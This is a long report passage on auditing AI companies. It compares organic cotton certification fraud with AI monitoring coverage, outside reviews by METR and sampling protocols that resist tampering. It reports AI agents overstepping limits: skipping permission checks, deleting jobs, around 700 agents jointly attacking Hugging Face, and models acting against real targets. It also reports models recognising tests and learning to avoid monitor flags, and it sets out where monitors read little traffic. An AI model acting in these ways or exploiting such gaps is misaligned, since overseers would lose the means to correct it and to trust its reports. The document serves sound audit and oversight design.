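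APEDA (2025) called the allegations unfounded the next day. It counted 4,712 active groups with about 1.93 million farmers, who grow cotton and many other crops across 31 states and territories. It also denied paying farmers the subsidy of 50,000 rupees per hectare cited in the allegations. APEDA said that internal inspectors visit every farmer twice a year, certifiers audit every group annually and visit a sample of its farms, and the national accreditation body makes unannounced visits.

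In the same statement, APEDA acknowledged "malpractices and misuse" of group certification, which it said could happen under any regulatory system. It had responded with stricter rules and many more unannounced inspections. Earlier that month, APEDA's *Procedure for Additional Checks for Certification of Organic Cotton Production* (2025) had also restricted each certifier of organic cotton to designated zones. The rebuttal gives good reason to doubt the size of Singh's estimate, but APEDA does not dispute that some groups and certifiers broke the rules.

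More penalties followed within months. APEDA's October circular, *Decision of the Sub Committee of the National Accreditation Body (NAB)* (2025), lists action against six certifiers for serious failures in certification. The subcommittee ended one certifier's accreditation, suspended three for a year, and fined the other two and restricted them to working in their home states. All six had been on the government's December 2024 list of certifiers accredited for organic cotton, but the circular does not list the crops involved. One of the six, Uttarakhand's state agency, had issued certificates without proper verification, according to Rural Voice's *Irregularities in Organic Certification! Penalty of ₹10 Lakh Imposed on Uttarakhand Agency*.

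An AI auditor could be just as careless, so somebody would have to re-inspect a sample of its work, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

### Farmers who did not know they were members

A group's member list may include real people who never agreed to join. Textile Insights' *Probe Launched Into Alleged Organic Cotton Certification Fraud* (February 2026) reported that APEDA and the state certifier in Odisha, in eastern India, were investigating several companies. According to the preliminary findings, many listed farmers had never grown organic cotton, and in several cases the companies had registered farmers without their knowledge. Investigators also found forged documents, inflated land records, and declared areas that did not match production.

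The companies remain under investigation, and these findings may change. Apparel Resources attributes the claim about the farmers' names to local sources. Ecotextile News reported a similar problem in 2022, citing an Indian newspaper report that APEDA had found farmers who did not know they were certified as organic.

If investigators confirm the allegations, the companies got around the requirement that every farmer sign an agreement and receive an internal inspection. Someone could have filled out the agreements and inspection records in an office. Visiting the farms would expose this only if the inspector spoke to the farmer alone and asked the right question. Calling a random sample of the people on the list would be much cheaper, but the phone numbers would have to come from someone other than the company.

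The investigators were also suspicious because about 95 per cent of the cotton seed sold in the district was Bt cotton, a genetically modified type that organic rules prohibit. This does not prove fraud, since farmers could have saved seed or bought it elsewhere, but it suggests that a large organic harvest from the district would need an explanation. The investigators believe that some companies bought conventional cotton and sold it as organic for about 30 per cent more.

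### Checking whether the totals agree

Several of these frauds create more organic produce on paper than the farms could have grown. An auditor can look for the excess by comparing totals, a check known as reconciliation or mass balance. For a group that handles only its members' crops:

Possible organic sales = opening stock + members' harvest − losses − closing stock

The auditor estimates the group's total harvest from area and yield, much as the group does when it checks each farmer's deliveries. If sales exceed the estimate, some of the produce came from elsewhere or one of the figures is wrong. The check covers every farm at once, so its power does not depend on how many farms the auditor visits.

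In Togo, the certifier compared how much pineapple and papaya the group had bought with how much it had sold to the EU, and the totals matched. This comparison can detect sales with no matching purchase, but it cannot detect fruit bought from uncertified farms and recorded with false receipts. To detect that, the auditor must compare sales with how much the certified farms could produce.

The European Commission also found weaknesses in how the certifier compared sales with production capacity. The certifier used annual figures, which can hide an impossible quantity in a single month, and left out sales outside the EU. Suppose a group can grow 1,000 tonnes but sells 1,500 as organic, 800 to the EU and 700 to other countries. The certifier compares only the 800 tonnes with the capacity of 1,000 and finds nothing wrong, although at least 500 tonnes must have come from elsewhere.

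The limit is also only as accurate as the yield estimate, and the certifier acknowledged that various factors could change its estimates by a factor of two. A group that harvested 1,000 tonnes might then have an approved capacity of 2,000 tonnes, and could double its sales with bought-in crops without exceeding the limit. Measuring the yield on a small random sample of farms could therefore be more useful than a much larger number of ordinary inspections.

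In the certification of Indian organic cotton, nobody could see all the figures. APEDA's database tracked the crop only as far as the gin, where GOTS and another private standard took over. Staff at the certifier Control Union told Ecotextile News that 32 certifiers worked at farm level and 18 others from the gin onwards. GOTS said it required certifiers to check that volumes were plausible, but the magazine's sources at certifiers said this was impossible because they did not know the total quantity of organic cotton.

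A fraudster could use one certificate for 100 tonnes at two mills with different certifiers. Each certifier would see 100 tonnes arriving and 100 tonnes leaving, and only someone with figures from both mills would notice that 100 tonnes had become 200. Gerald Hermann, a founder of a tracing system called Check Organic, told Ecotextile News that he had offered the industry a way to make such comparisons and that standards bodies had turned it down. He had a commercial interest in the system, but the lack of such comparisons was a real weakness.

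An AI auditor could compare the sessions in a company's log with the computing time on its cloud provider's bill. If the log accounted for only 90 per cent of the bill, the auditor would have reason to suspect missing sessions before reading any. The comparison would not show what happened in the missing sessions or detect violations in sessions that the company had logged correctly. It would also be much weaker for a company that ran its own hardware and so controlled both sets of figures.

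### What brought the failures to light

More farm visits can uncover ordinary violations that earlier samples missed by chance, but they could not have sped up the slow corrections in Togo or exposed the forged certificates in India. They would also help little where a certifier approves groups without proper checks, since it could inspect a larger sample just as carelessly.

Information from outsiders prompted the 2024 audits, and the unannounced visits then confirmed that something was wrong. Both steps were necessary, because a media report can be mistaken and inspectors without a lead would have had thousands of Indian groups to choose from. An AI scheme could similarly let employees and customers contact the external auditor directly, and let the auditor investigate without telling the company first.

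Protecting sources can make problems harder to correct. Transparentem, a non-profit that looks for abuses in supply chains, investigated cotton farms in Madhya Pradesh in 2022 and 2023. Its report, *From Field to Fabric* (2025), describes evidence of child labour and, on farms connected to one supplier, "potential organic integrity concerns". Transparentem withheld the workers' names and the farms' exact locations to protect people from retaliation. The suppliers therefore could not verify the findings, and one said it could not start its usual process for helping the people affected.

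For AI, an auditor could receive the confidential details and look for the same violation in the company's records without identifying the source. This would work best if the violation happened many times. If only one employee could have known about a particular session, asking the company for that session's log might reveal who reported the violation.

### How common such failures are

None of these cases gives a failure rate. India had 4,712 active groups in July 2025, and the ministry's answer mentioned the termination of one cotton group in 2024. Auditors visited only some of the groups and chose them after complaints, so other failures may have gone undetected. The six certifiers penalised in October 2025 were about a sixth of those active that summer, but that share is little help in estimating how many groups cheated or how much false organic produce they sold.

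The best-known estimate is much higher but rests on little public evidence. Crispin Argento, who had led an organic cotton organisation and then founded a sourcing company, told Ecotextile News in 2022 that as much as two-thirds of certified organic cotton was probably conventional. He was promoting a different way of buying cotton. His figure may be right, but it covers the whole supply chain, including fraud after the cotton left the farm.

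Known cases may also come disproportionately from the organisations that keep the best records. Transparentem could connect farms to the supplier Remei more easily because Remei knew exactly which farms it bought from. Another supplier bought cotton that gins had already mixed, so nobody could trace it to particular farms. A count of confirmed problems might therefore make the more transparent supplier look worse. AI companies that keep complete logs and admit outside auditors could face the same disadvantage.

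The cases may also make tips and surprise visits look more effective than they are. When an internal inspector finds a forbidden pesticide and the group bars the crop, newspapers have nothing to report. The frauds that become public are mostly those that routine checks missed, so some other method must have exposed them. To compare the methods fairly, researchers would also need to count the violations that internal inspectors caught and corrected.

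APEDA could measure the failure rate by auditing groups drawn at random from its national list, thoroughly and without notice. Auditing about 355 of the 4,712 groups would be enough to estimate the share with serious faults to within five percentage points, according to the survey formula that Benzing and Piepho recommend for certifiers. The estimate would still miss any fault the auditors could not recognise, and fraud by companies that forge certificates without belonging to a group.

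## Internal monitoring and outside review at AI companies

The companies that build the most advanced AI already run parts of both layers. They use monitors to review what AI agents have done, and some let outside researchers examine their safety claims. Most of the published detail is about agents that the companies' own staff use for coding and research, so it is only an indirect guide to how a company might monitor thousands of customers' deployments.

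*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the usual arrangement for offline monitoring. A monitor reads the transcript of an agent's session after the agent has acted and flags anything suspicious. Human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is concerning and how to respond. Because the monitor runs after the event, it can help prevent a repeat of a harmful action but cannot stop the first one. GovAI knew of only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, that had published anything about such monitoring, and knew of nothing comparable from Google.

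### How much the monitors read

Anthropic published unusually precise figures on monitoring coverage in a 186-page risk report in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the report, lists the share of each kind of internal traffic that two monitors read. Both monitors are Claude models. One reads only what the agent wrote, and the other also reads the prompt the agent was responding to.

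The last two columns of the table give the calculated chance that a monitor reads at least one harmful item if an agent produces 10 or 100 of them, assuming that the company selects each item independently.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read | 10 harmful items | 100 harmful items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning and output from common agent software | Output only | All | 100% | 100% |
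| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| Other reasoning and output that involves tools | Output only | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other traffic that involves tools | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.2% | 2% |

The true chances of a monitor reading an action may be higher in long sessions, because a prompt often repeats the agent's earlier steps. That is probably why about half of all text from agent software reaches the second monitor at some point. But if an agent takes a single harmful action in the fourth kind of traffic, the chance that any monitor will read it is only 1 in 500. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all happened in that kind of traffic.

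Anthropic does not seem to have set these rates by risk alone. The best-covered traffic comes from the agent software that most staff use, which is also the easiest to connect to a monitor. A farm group would have the same problem if it inspected every farm beside the main road and one in 500 of the rest. A violator on a remote farm would have little to fear, even if the inspectors were excellent and the average coverage was respectable.

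A second automated stage removes false alarms and leaves about 50 sessions a week, or 2,600 a year, for Anthropic's researchers to read. That load is manageable, but the low number isn't evidence of safety by itself, because a filter that discarded real violations would also leave few sessions to read.

Anthropic has other internal checks. The table of contents of its February 2026 risk report lists staff noticing odd behaviour in ordinary use, reviews of proposed code changes, security monitoring and ways for outside users to report problems. A later Anthropic report adds "blocking" controls, which stop an action before it happens, and sandboxes, closed environments that limit what an agent can reach. These controls partly make up for thin monitoring, since an agent without permission to delete a file cannot delete it, whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

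Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that its offline monitoring now also covers most other forms of internal agent use, so the August rates may understate how much it reads today. Some sessions may still go unread, because a category can be covered at a low sampling rate.

The computing that monitoring requires is one reason to read only a sample. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing OpenAI uses during development. Constellation Research's *OpenAI: We'll hit pause on model reinforcement learning for safety* quotes the company as saying that it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tested its research environments and expanded its monitoring. A certifier could set a similar standing rule that a company may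 not add deployments faster than it can monitor them.

### Agents and filters that nobody was watching

The August report also describes an accident that Anthropic's monitoring did not cover. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led this agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many other jobs running on the machines. Staff found out when they noticed that the jobs were missing.

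Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this without a record. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping their permission checks. As of August, offline monitoring still did not cover every employee or all use of sensitive machines.

These agents are like farms missing from the member list in group certification. An external auditor who sampled sessions from the company's logs could not have found them at any sample size. Comparing the logs with the computing time the agents used might have shown that some activity was not logged.

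The second failure lasted much longer, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic ran all the traffic from its human-feedback contractors, about 50,000 people who rate and test its models, without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. The contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. The Next Web covered the failure in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

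Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the transcripts it had kept. Excluding authorised safety testing, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no worrying misuse in them. Contractors may well have done no harm, but the case shows why auditors test controls as well as outcomes. If misuse was extremely rare, an auditor could have read thousands of these chats and found nothing wrong, whereas one planted question that the filter should have blocked would probably have exposed the fault on the first day.

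Outsiders know about both failures because Anthropic published them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the disclosures alarming but became slightly more positive about the company overall, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. A certification scheme would similarly need to give companies some credit for disclosing gaps, so that they do not gain by hiding them.

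### What the published catch rates leave out

Companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are invented transcripts of harmful things a misaligned agent might do. The method is the same as planting known violations. GovAI concludes that outsiders still cannot judge how effective the monitoring is at either company, because each reports only part of the result.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how many of these transcripts get through the later filters and reach a person. Suppose a company plants 100 attacks. The monitor flags 90, the filter passes 60 of those to reviewers, and the reviewers recognise 48 as serious. The company could truthfully publish a catch rate of 90 per cent, although its whole system caught 48 per cent. If the monitor reads only 5 per cent of the traffic in which such an attack would occur, the chance of catching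 a single real one falls to 2.4 per cent.

OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that its employees had independently flagged. As GovAI points out, this is weak evidence that the monitor catches most violations if employees notice only obvious cases. For example, there might be 1,000 violations, 50 of them obvious. If employees report 20 of the obvious ones, and the monitor catches all 50 but only a tenth of the other 950, it will have flagged every case the employees reported while missing 855 violations.

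GovAI asks companies to publish five things:

- The share of model output they monitor in each type of deployment
- The share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- The share of those that reviewers escalate
- The time between an attack and its detection
- Evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones

Multiplying the first three together, as in the example above, gives an overall catch rate. An external auditor would want the same numbers from its own planted cases rather than the company's. The time lag matters because an agent can do a lot between its first violation and when somebody reads about it. The last item is the hardest to satisfy, since nobody has a large collection of real attacks by misaligned agents to compare with.

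Real failures, where they exist, make better test material. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on difficult problems for long periods. When a limited number of staff used it, the model took kinds of unwanted actions that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging one action at a time. It can pause the agent and alert the user.

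Before restoring access, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. That is encouraging, but OpenAI assessed the severity itself, and it had designed the safeguards after studying these same failures. New kinds of misbehaviour would be a harder test.

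Another weakness is that the user who receives the alert also decides whether the monitor was mistaken and the agent may carry on. Users know their task best and can often recognise a false alarm at once, but they also want the work finished, which gives them a reason to dismiss valid alerts. A company could let users make the immediate decision and have a separate team re-examine a sample of the alerts they dismissed.

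METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had a staff member spend three weeks in early 2026 attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic had fixed some of them by August. METR has carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI, and its June 2026 progress report lists this kind of work alongside its evaluations of models before release.

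Such an exercise shows that somebody can evade a monitor and how, but it does not measure how often agents do so. Anthropic withheld some known weaknesses from its public report to keep descriptions of them out of search engines and the training data of future models. That seems sensible, but it means only an auditor with confidential access can check whether the company has fixed them.

Using a monitor in training can also make it a less accurate measure of violations. If training penalises a model whenever the monitor flags something, the model may learn to avoid flags instead of violations. Anthropic says it modified the classifier it uses in some training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. An auditor would need to know which monitors have influenced training, and would preferably keep one monitor out of training.

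### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's 2026 reviews are the most detailed public example of outside review at an AI company. They mostly examine whether Anthropic's evidence supports the claims in its risk reports.

The first review, by METR (2026) in March, dealt with the risk that the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work inside Anthropic. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report, which contained five passages missing from the public text, according to METR's account of its evidence. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal team's critique and answered more than two dozen questions. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly.

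In May, METR (2026) was more critical, finding that the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger from AI that automates AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

METR returned to the subject in the autumn with its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the level at which the company's safety policy treats automated research as a growing danger.

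This disagreement became known because METR could compare the public and private versions. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report in August described a large speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a doubling. In the unredacted text, the company gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling or how uncertain the company was about it.

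METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a longer study released on the same day, was much more heavily redacted. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to reveal that it had done so and whether an important finding depended on the removed information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up.

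Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary, according to Brinsa. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

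This kind of secrecy does not have to ruin an audit. Farm certifiers do not publish a cooperative's accounts, but shoppers rely on the certificate because an accreditation body can inspect the certifier's files. METR has no equivalent body to check its work. A second auditor, bound by the same confidentiality agreement, could examine a random sample of the redacted evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusions. This would work like the back-checks in Gujarat and reveal nothing to Anthropic's competitors.

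METR's access was also limited, which matters more than the limits on what it could publish. Over eleven weeks, METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training measurements, and it interviewed researchers. The access was better than METR had expected, but Anthropic could decline any request. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Anthropic's control of the evidence would limit the assessment to grade 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale of independence.

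Evaluators also depend on AI companies' goodwill for access to their models. METR has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and these companies have given it access and free model use for its research. An evaluator that loses a company's goodwill might lose that access. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it has kept its independence so far, but a certification scheme should not rely on the character of one organisation. A law or contract could guarantee auditors access for a fixed term, whatever they find.

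Anthropic also had a Claude model review the August report before publication. The Next Web reports that the model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The output began with a warning that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment. A check this fast could be useful as an additional internal control, and Anthropic could run it on every report. But it could not replace an external auditor, because Anthropic trained and chose the reviewer and supplied the evidence.

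### Who draws the sample

None of these reviews appears to have used a random sample of deployments or their sessions. METR chose the documents, questions and monitoring systems that seemed important, a form of risk-based selection. This works for judging whether a company's argument is sound, but it cannot be used to estimate how many violations the monitor missed in a given month.

AI companies already use random sampling internally. Anthropic's monitors read fixed shares of several kinds of traffic, so the company already has software to select sessions from a large stream. An external auditor could use the same software to sample sessions that the monitor had read and cleared, provided the auditor controlled the selection. Such an audit still seems to need permission, privacy protection and someone to read the sessions, more than new technology.

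Proposals for stricter outside audits have so far focused more on depth than on sampling. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from an audit of particular systems over a limited time to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's eleven-week assessment seems closer to the lower end, because it took place over a fixed period and relied on company records.

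An assurance level describes how much deception an audit could withstand, but not how many deployments the auditor examined. An auditor could examine one deployment out of 10,000 to the highest standard and learn little about the rest, or skim all 10,000 and be deceived about every one. A certificate for a large group of deployments would have to state both the assurance level and the sample.

A company could also set up an internal audit team. In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), Schuett recommends one that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, as is common at banks and other large companies. Other staff would operate the monitors, and the audit team would test whether they do their job. It would also give employees somewhere to take their concerns.

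An internal audit team would add a layer between the monitor and the external auditor. It could have noticed, for example, that nobody had tested the contractors' biology filters for eleven months. The external auditor could then use some of the team's work, on the same conditions that financial auditors apply when using the work of a client's internal auditors. Group certification has no exact equivalent of this team, because the manager of a farm's internal control system usually both runs and supervises the inspections.

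Internal audit has drawbacks. The board might be content with reassuring reports, and internal auditors depend on the company for their salaries and careers. A small developer might have too few suitable people to staff both a monitoring team and an audit team. Internal audit is therefore best seen as a way to find faults earlier, and the external sample is still needed to show outsiders that it works.

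### The White House accord

Outside auditing may soon become normal at the largest American AI developers. On 29 September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November that the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. In December, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

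On paper, this is close to the two-layer design, with a common standard for the internal team and the outside auditor. But if everyone meets the deadlines, the auditors will start a month before they have an agreed standard to audit against, and early contracts may set an auditor's access before anyone has decided what it needs to see.

The accord is voluntary, so companies and the government can begin within months instead of waiting for legislation, and can change a requirement that turns out to be useless. But companies that fail the checks face no legal penalty. The accord therefore relies on their fear of losing customers, investors or political favour, which may be considerable for companies that are in the news every day.

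Letting AI companies hire their own auditors raises the conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues studied in Gujarat, where plants chose and paid their auditors. Without a new law, AI companies could adopt the measures tested there, which were paying auditors from a central fund, assigning them to plants, and back-checking their work. The January standards could also specify how auditors must select deployments. A standard that only requires a monitoring policy would let a company pass with monitors that read one session in 5,000.

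### Agents that act together

Unlike farmers, AI agents may not decide separately whether to break the rules, as an incident in July 2026 showed. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

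This is stronger dependence than a shared flaw in a model would create. Two deployments with the same flaw may still misbehave at different times and for different reasons. Here the agents exchanged information, so one agent's behaviour could change what the others did. An auditor who counted the 700 participants as 700 independent violations, rather than as one event, would badly overestimate how much they had learned about how often such events happen.

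A random sample of five of the 1,200 agents, drawn afterwards, would have had about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one participant. The same sample drawn a little earlier could have found no violations and given false reassurance about what the agents were about to do together. If hundreds of agents can go wrong at once, a low violation rate on an ordinary day does not limit the damage they could do later.

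To adjust for this, an auditor could sample whole runs, including all their agents and messages, instead of single-agent sessions wherever agents can communicate. A company could also treat one confirmed violation as a reason to examine every agent that had contact with the violator, much as IAF requires a company to check whether a fault at one site exists at the others. The internal control system would have to record which agents could communicate, including through unintended channels.

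Reviewing sessions one at a time also misses harm spread across many of them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against its customers and caught several of them only by looking across many requests over time, since each request could look harmless on its own. The company is therefore moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who currently have zero-retention agreements.

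Some customers have their sessions deleted, often for good reasons such as medical or legal confidentiality, but an auditor cannot re-inspect a deleted session. Even if records were kept for 30 days, an auditor who came once a year would see only the last month, and a company that knew the date could change its behavior for that month. The auditor would have to sample throughout the year, perhaps by setting aside a few encrypted sessions each day and opening them later.

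Agents also behave differently from one attempt to the next. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, after removing the usual safeguards and deliberately allowing internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets online. An auditor who checked one run at random would have had a 92 per cent chance of picking one where this didn't happen. A deployment that passes one inspection may therefore need several more before the auditor can conclude much about it.

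### Models that suspect a test

Factories can behave differently on days when they expect monitoring, as Zou found with American air pollution. AI models can likewise behave differently in tests if they can tell a test from real work. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a staged situation meant to reveal whether a model will misbehave.

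The finding could make a clean result much harder to interpret, although it does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of sessions when it has no suspicion, and never does so when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of staged sessions, it breaks the rule in only 0.04 per cent of them. An auditor who staged 300 sessions would then have an 89 per cent chance of finding no violations. That chance would fall to 5 per cent if the auditor instead reviewed 300 sessions of real work in which the model suspected nothing.

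If a model suspects a test as often in ordinary sessions as in staged ones, it will behave the same in both, and the staged sessions are a fair sample. The auditor therefore needs to compare how often the model suspects a test in each. A company could measure this for ordinary sessions by searching its logs for reasoning about being tested, although a model might also recognise a test without writing anything down.

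One response is to make tests more realistic. AI Brief (2026), a news summary, describes a method OpenAI published in June that rebuilds test situations from real conversations. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed. It also tried the method on 120,000 records of its internal coding agents, with simulated tools so that nothing real could be damaged. The company says models were less likely to recognise these as tests. Its predictions of how often a behaviour would appear after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a predicted rate of 10 in 100,000 might turn out to be 15, or about 7.

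That accuracy would be good enough for many decisions, but the method can reproduce only the kinds of situation that have already occurred. The company also chooses the conversations and builds the simulation. An external auditor could ask to select some of the conversations at random and compare the simulated results with what the model did in the original sessions.

The other response is to review real work after it is finished. The agent cannot adjust a finished session to suit an auditor who selects it a month later. OpenAI's experience with its long-running model supports this approach, because the model's failures appeared when staff used it and not in earlier tests.

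Auditors can test a monitor by planting invented transcripts that contain violations. These transcripts do not need to fool the agent, since the violation is already written into them. But the monitor is usually an AI model too, and it might flag an invented transcript because it looks artificial, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Auditors could check for this by planting harmless invented transcripts and seeing whether the monitor flags them more often than harmless real ones.

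Reviews of real work cannot replace staged tests altogether. For rare and very dangerous situations, such as an agent with access to a power station's controls, a staged test may be the only evidence available before harm occurs, even if the agent might recognise it as a test. Everyday violations, such as leaked customer data or unauthorised payments, are recorded in the logs of real work, so an auditor with a limited budget would do better to spend most of it reviewing those logs.

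## Protocols and simulations for sampled AI audits

An auditor who samples real work from a company's logs depends on the company to supply those logs. The company could drop the worst sessions beforehand, or keep drawing samples until a clean one came up. In 2026, researchers published ways to prevent this and simulated companies that adapt to their auditors. The evidence comes from proofs, laboratory tests and simulations, not from a full audit of an AI company.

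### Fixing the records before the draw

Karamuk and colleagues designed a protocol that makes a company commit to its records before anyone knows which ones the auditor will see. It uses hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the code. For a month of agent sessions, the protocol would work like this:

1. The company computes a hash of every session, mixing in a secret random number each time so that outsiders cannot guess a session's contents and test the guess.
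2. It signs the list of hashes, which also states what share of the sessions it will reveal and which future random number will select them.
3. It sends the list to several servers run by independent organisations. They record when the list arrived but never see the sessions.
4. A few seconds later, a public randomness beacon publishes the number. A network of organisations runs the beacon, and nobody can predict or choose its output unless enough of them collude.
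5. A fixed formula turns the number and the list into a sample. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
6. The company hands over the selected sessions with their secret numbers, and the auditor recomputes the hashes. A session that the company fails to produce counts as a failure.

The company cannot steer the draw because it fixed the list before the random number existed. The auditor cannot steer it either, for example towards a customer whose data a competitor wants to see. This holds as long as at least one of the required servers reports honestly when the list arrived. If all of them lied, the company could write its list after seeing the number.

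To stop the company from secretly repeating the draw, the company and the auditor agree on a name for the audit in advance, and each server accepts only one list under that name. After the draw, the auditor asks the servers directly what the company registered. Otherwise the company could see an unfavourable sample, claim the connection failed and start again. The company must also register under one known identity so that it can't try again under another.

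Even a fair draw can miss bad items if the sample is small. A 10 per cent sample will almost surely include at least one of fifty bad items, but has only a 10 per cent chance of including a single bad item. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that to deter a company from hiding one bad item, the loss from being caught would then have to be at least nine times the gain from hiding it. If the company could secretly draw five samples and choose which to use, it would be caught only if all five included the item. The chance of that is 1 in 100,000, so the loss would have to be 99,999 times the gain. Even if each sample covered 50 per cent of the items, the company would be caught only about 3 per cent of the time. Preventing repeat draws therefore matters more than enlarging the sample.

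The protocol needs little computing time or storage. A laptop committed to 100,000 items in a fifth of a second, and each item adds about 67 bytes to the list, so a million sessions would need about 67 megabytes. However, Karamuk and colleagues tested it only with servers on a local network, and nobody has yet used the current version in production.

### Records that never entered the list

A commitment shows that the listed records have not changed, but not that the list is complete. Farm groups have padded their lists with invented farmers, whereas an AI company would be more tempted to leave sessions out. A session omitted before step 1 has no hash, so no draw can select it.

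Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that signatures cannot reveal unrecorded actions. Suppose two companies have identical signed logs, but one also sent an unapproved email that it never recorded. Both logs pass every check, so an auditor who reads only the logs cannot tell the companies apart or certify that either approved every email. Refuting the claim that a company approved every email is easier, because one proven violation is enough.

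To support the claim, the auditor needs a second record that would reveal any missing email, such as the log of the mail gateway that all outgoing messages must pass through. In Zhao's invented example, the agent's signed log contains three emails and the gateway's log contains four.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of protection on harnesses, the programs that run agents and write their logs. They made one harness falsify its own log in 28 runs. They protected the log with a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before. The chain passed verification every time because it can reveal only changes made after the harness wrote an entry.

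They also kept a separate log, outside the harness, of the messages between the harness and the model. In a test with rules fixed beforehand, comparing the two logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. AI models that read only the harness's log did much worse, and the best at distinguishing altered from unaltered records caught about half of the alterations.

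Logs can also be incomplete by accident. Without any interference, SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's attempted actions out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

In the experiment, the researchers kept the second log. At an AI company, the gateway would probably belong to the company, so it would protect against a faulty agent or a careless team but not against dishonest management. Records from a bank, email provider or cloud provider would be stronger evidence. An external auditor could draw a random sample of entries from such records and look for the matching sessions in the company's list. If 1 per cent of the outside entries had no match, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one unmatched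 entry.

### Spot checks on a model's computation

An auditor may also want to know whether the company ran the model it said it ran. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a cloud provider's customer checks this by repeating small parts of the computation.

A language model passes data through a series of layers, and training repeats this over many steps. The method divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends the customer hashes of these numbers. When the work is finished, the customer chooses some blocks to check. A secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot inspect, repeats those blocks and compares the results. The customer learns only whether they match, so the model stays secret.

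The table gives the calculated chance of detecting different kinds of cheating when a provider trains the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 2,048 examples.

| What the provider does | Blocks the customer checks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% at random | 99% |
| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% at random | 87% |
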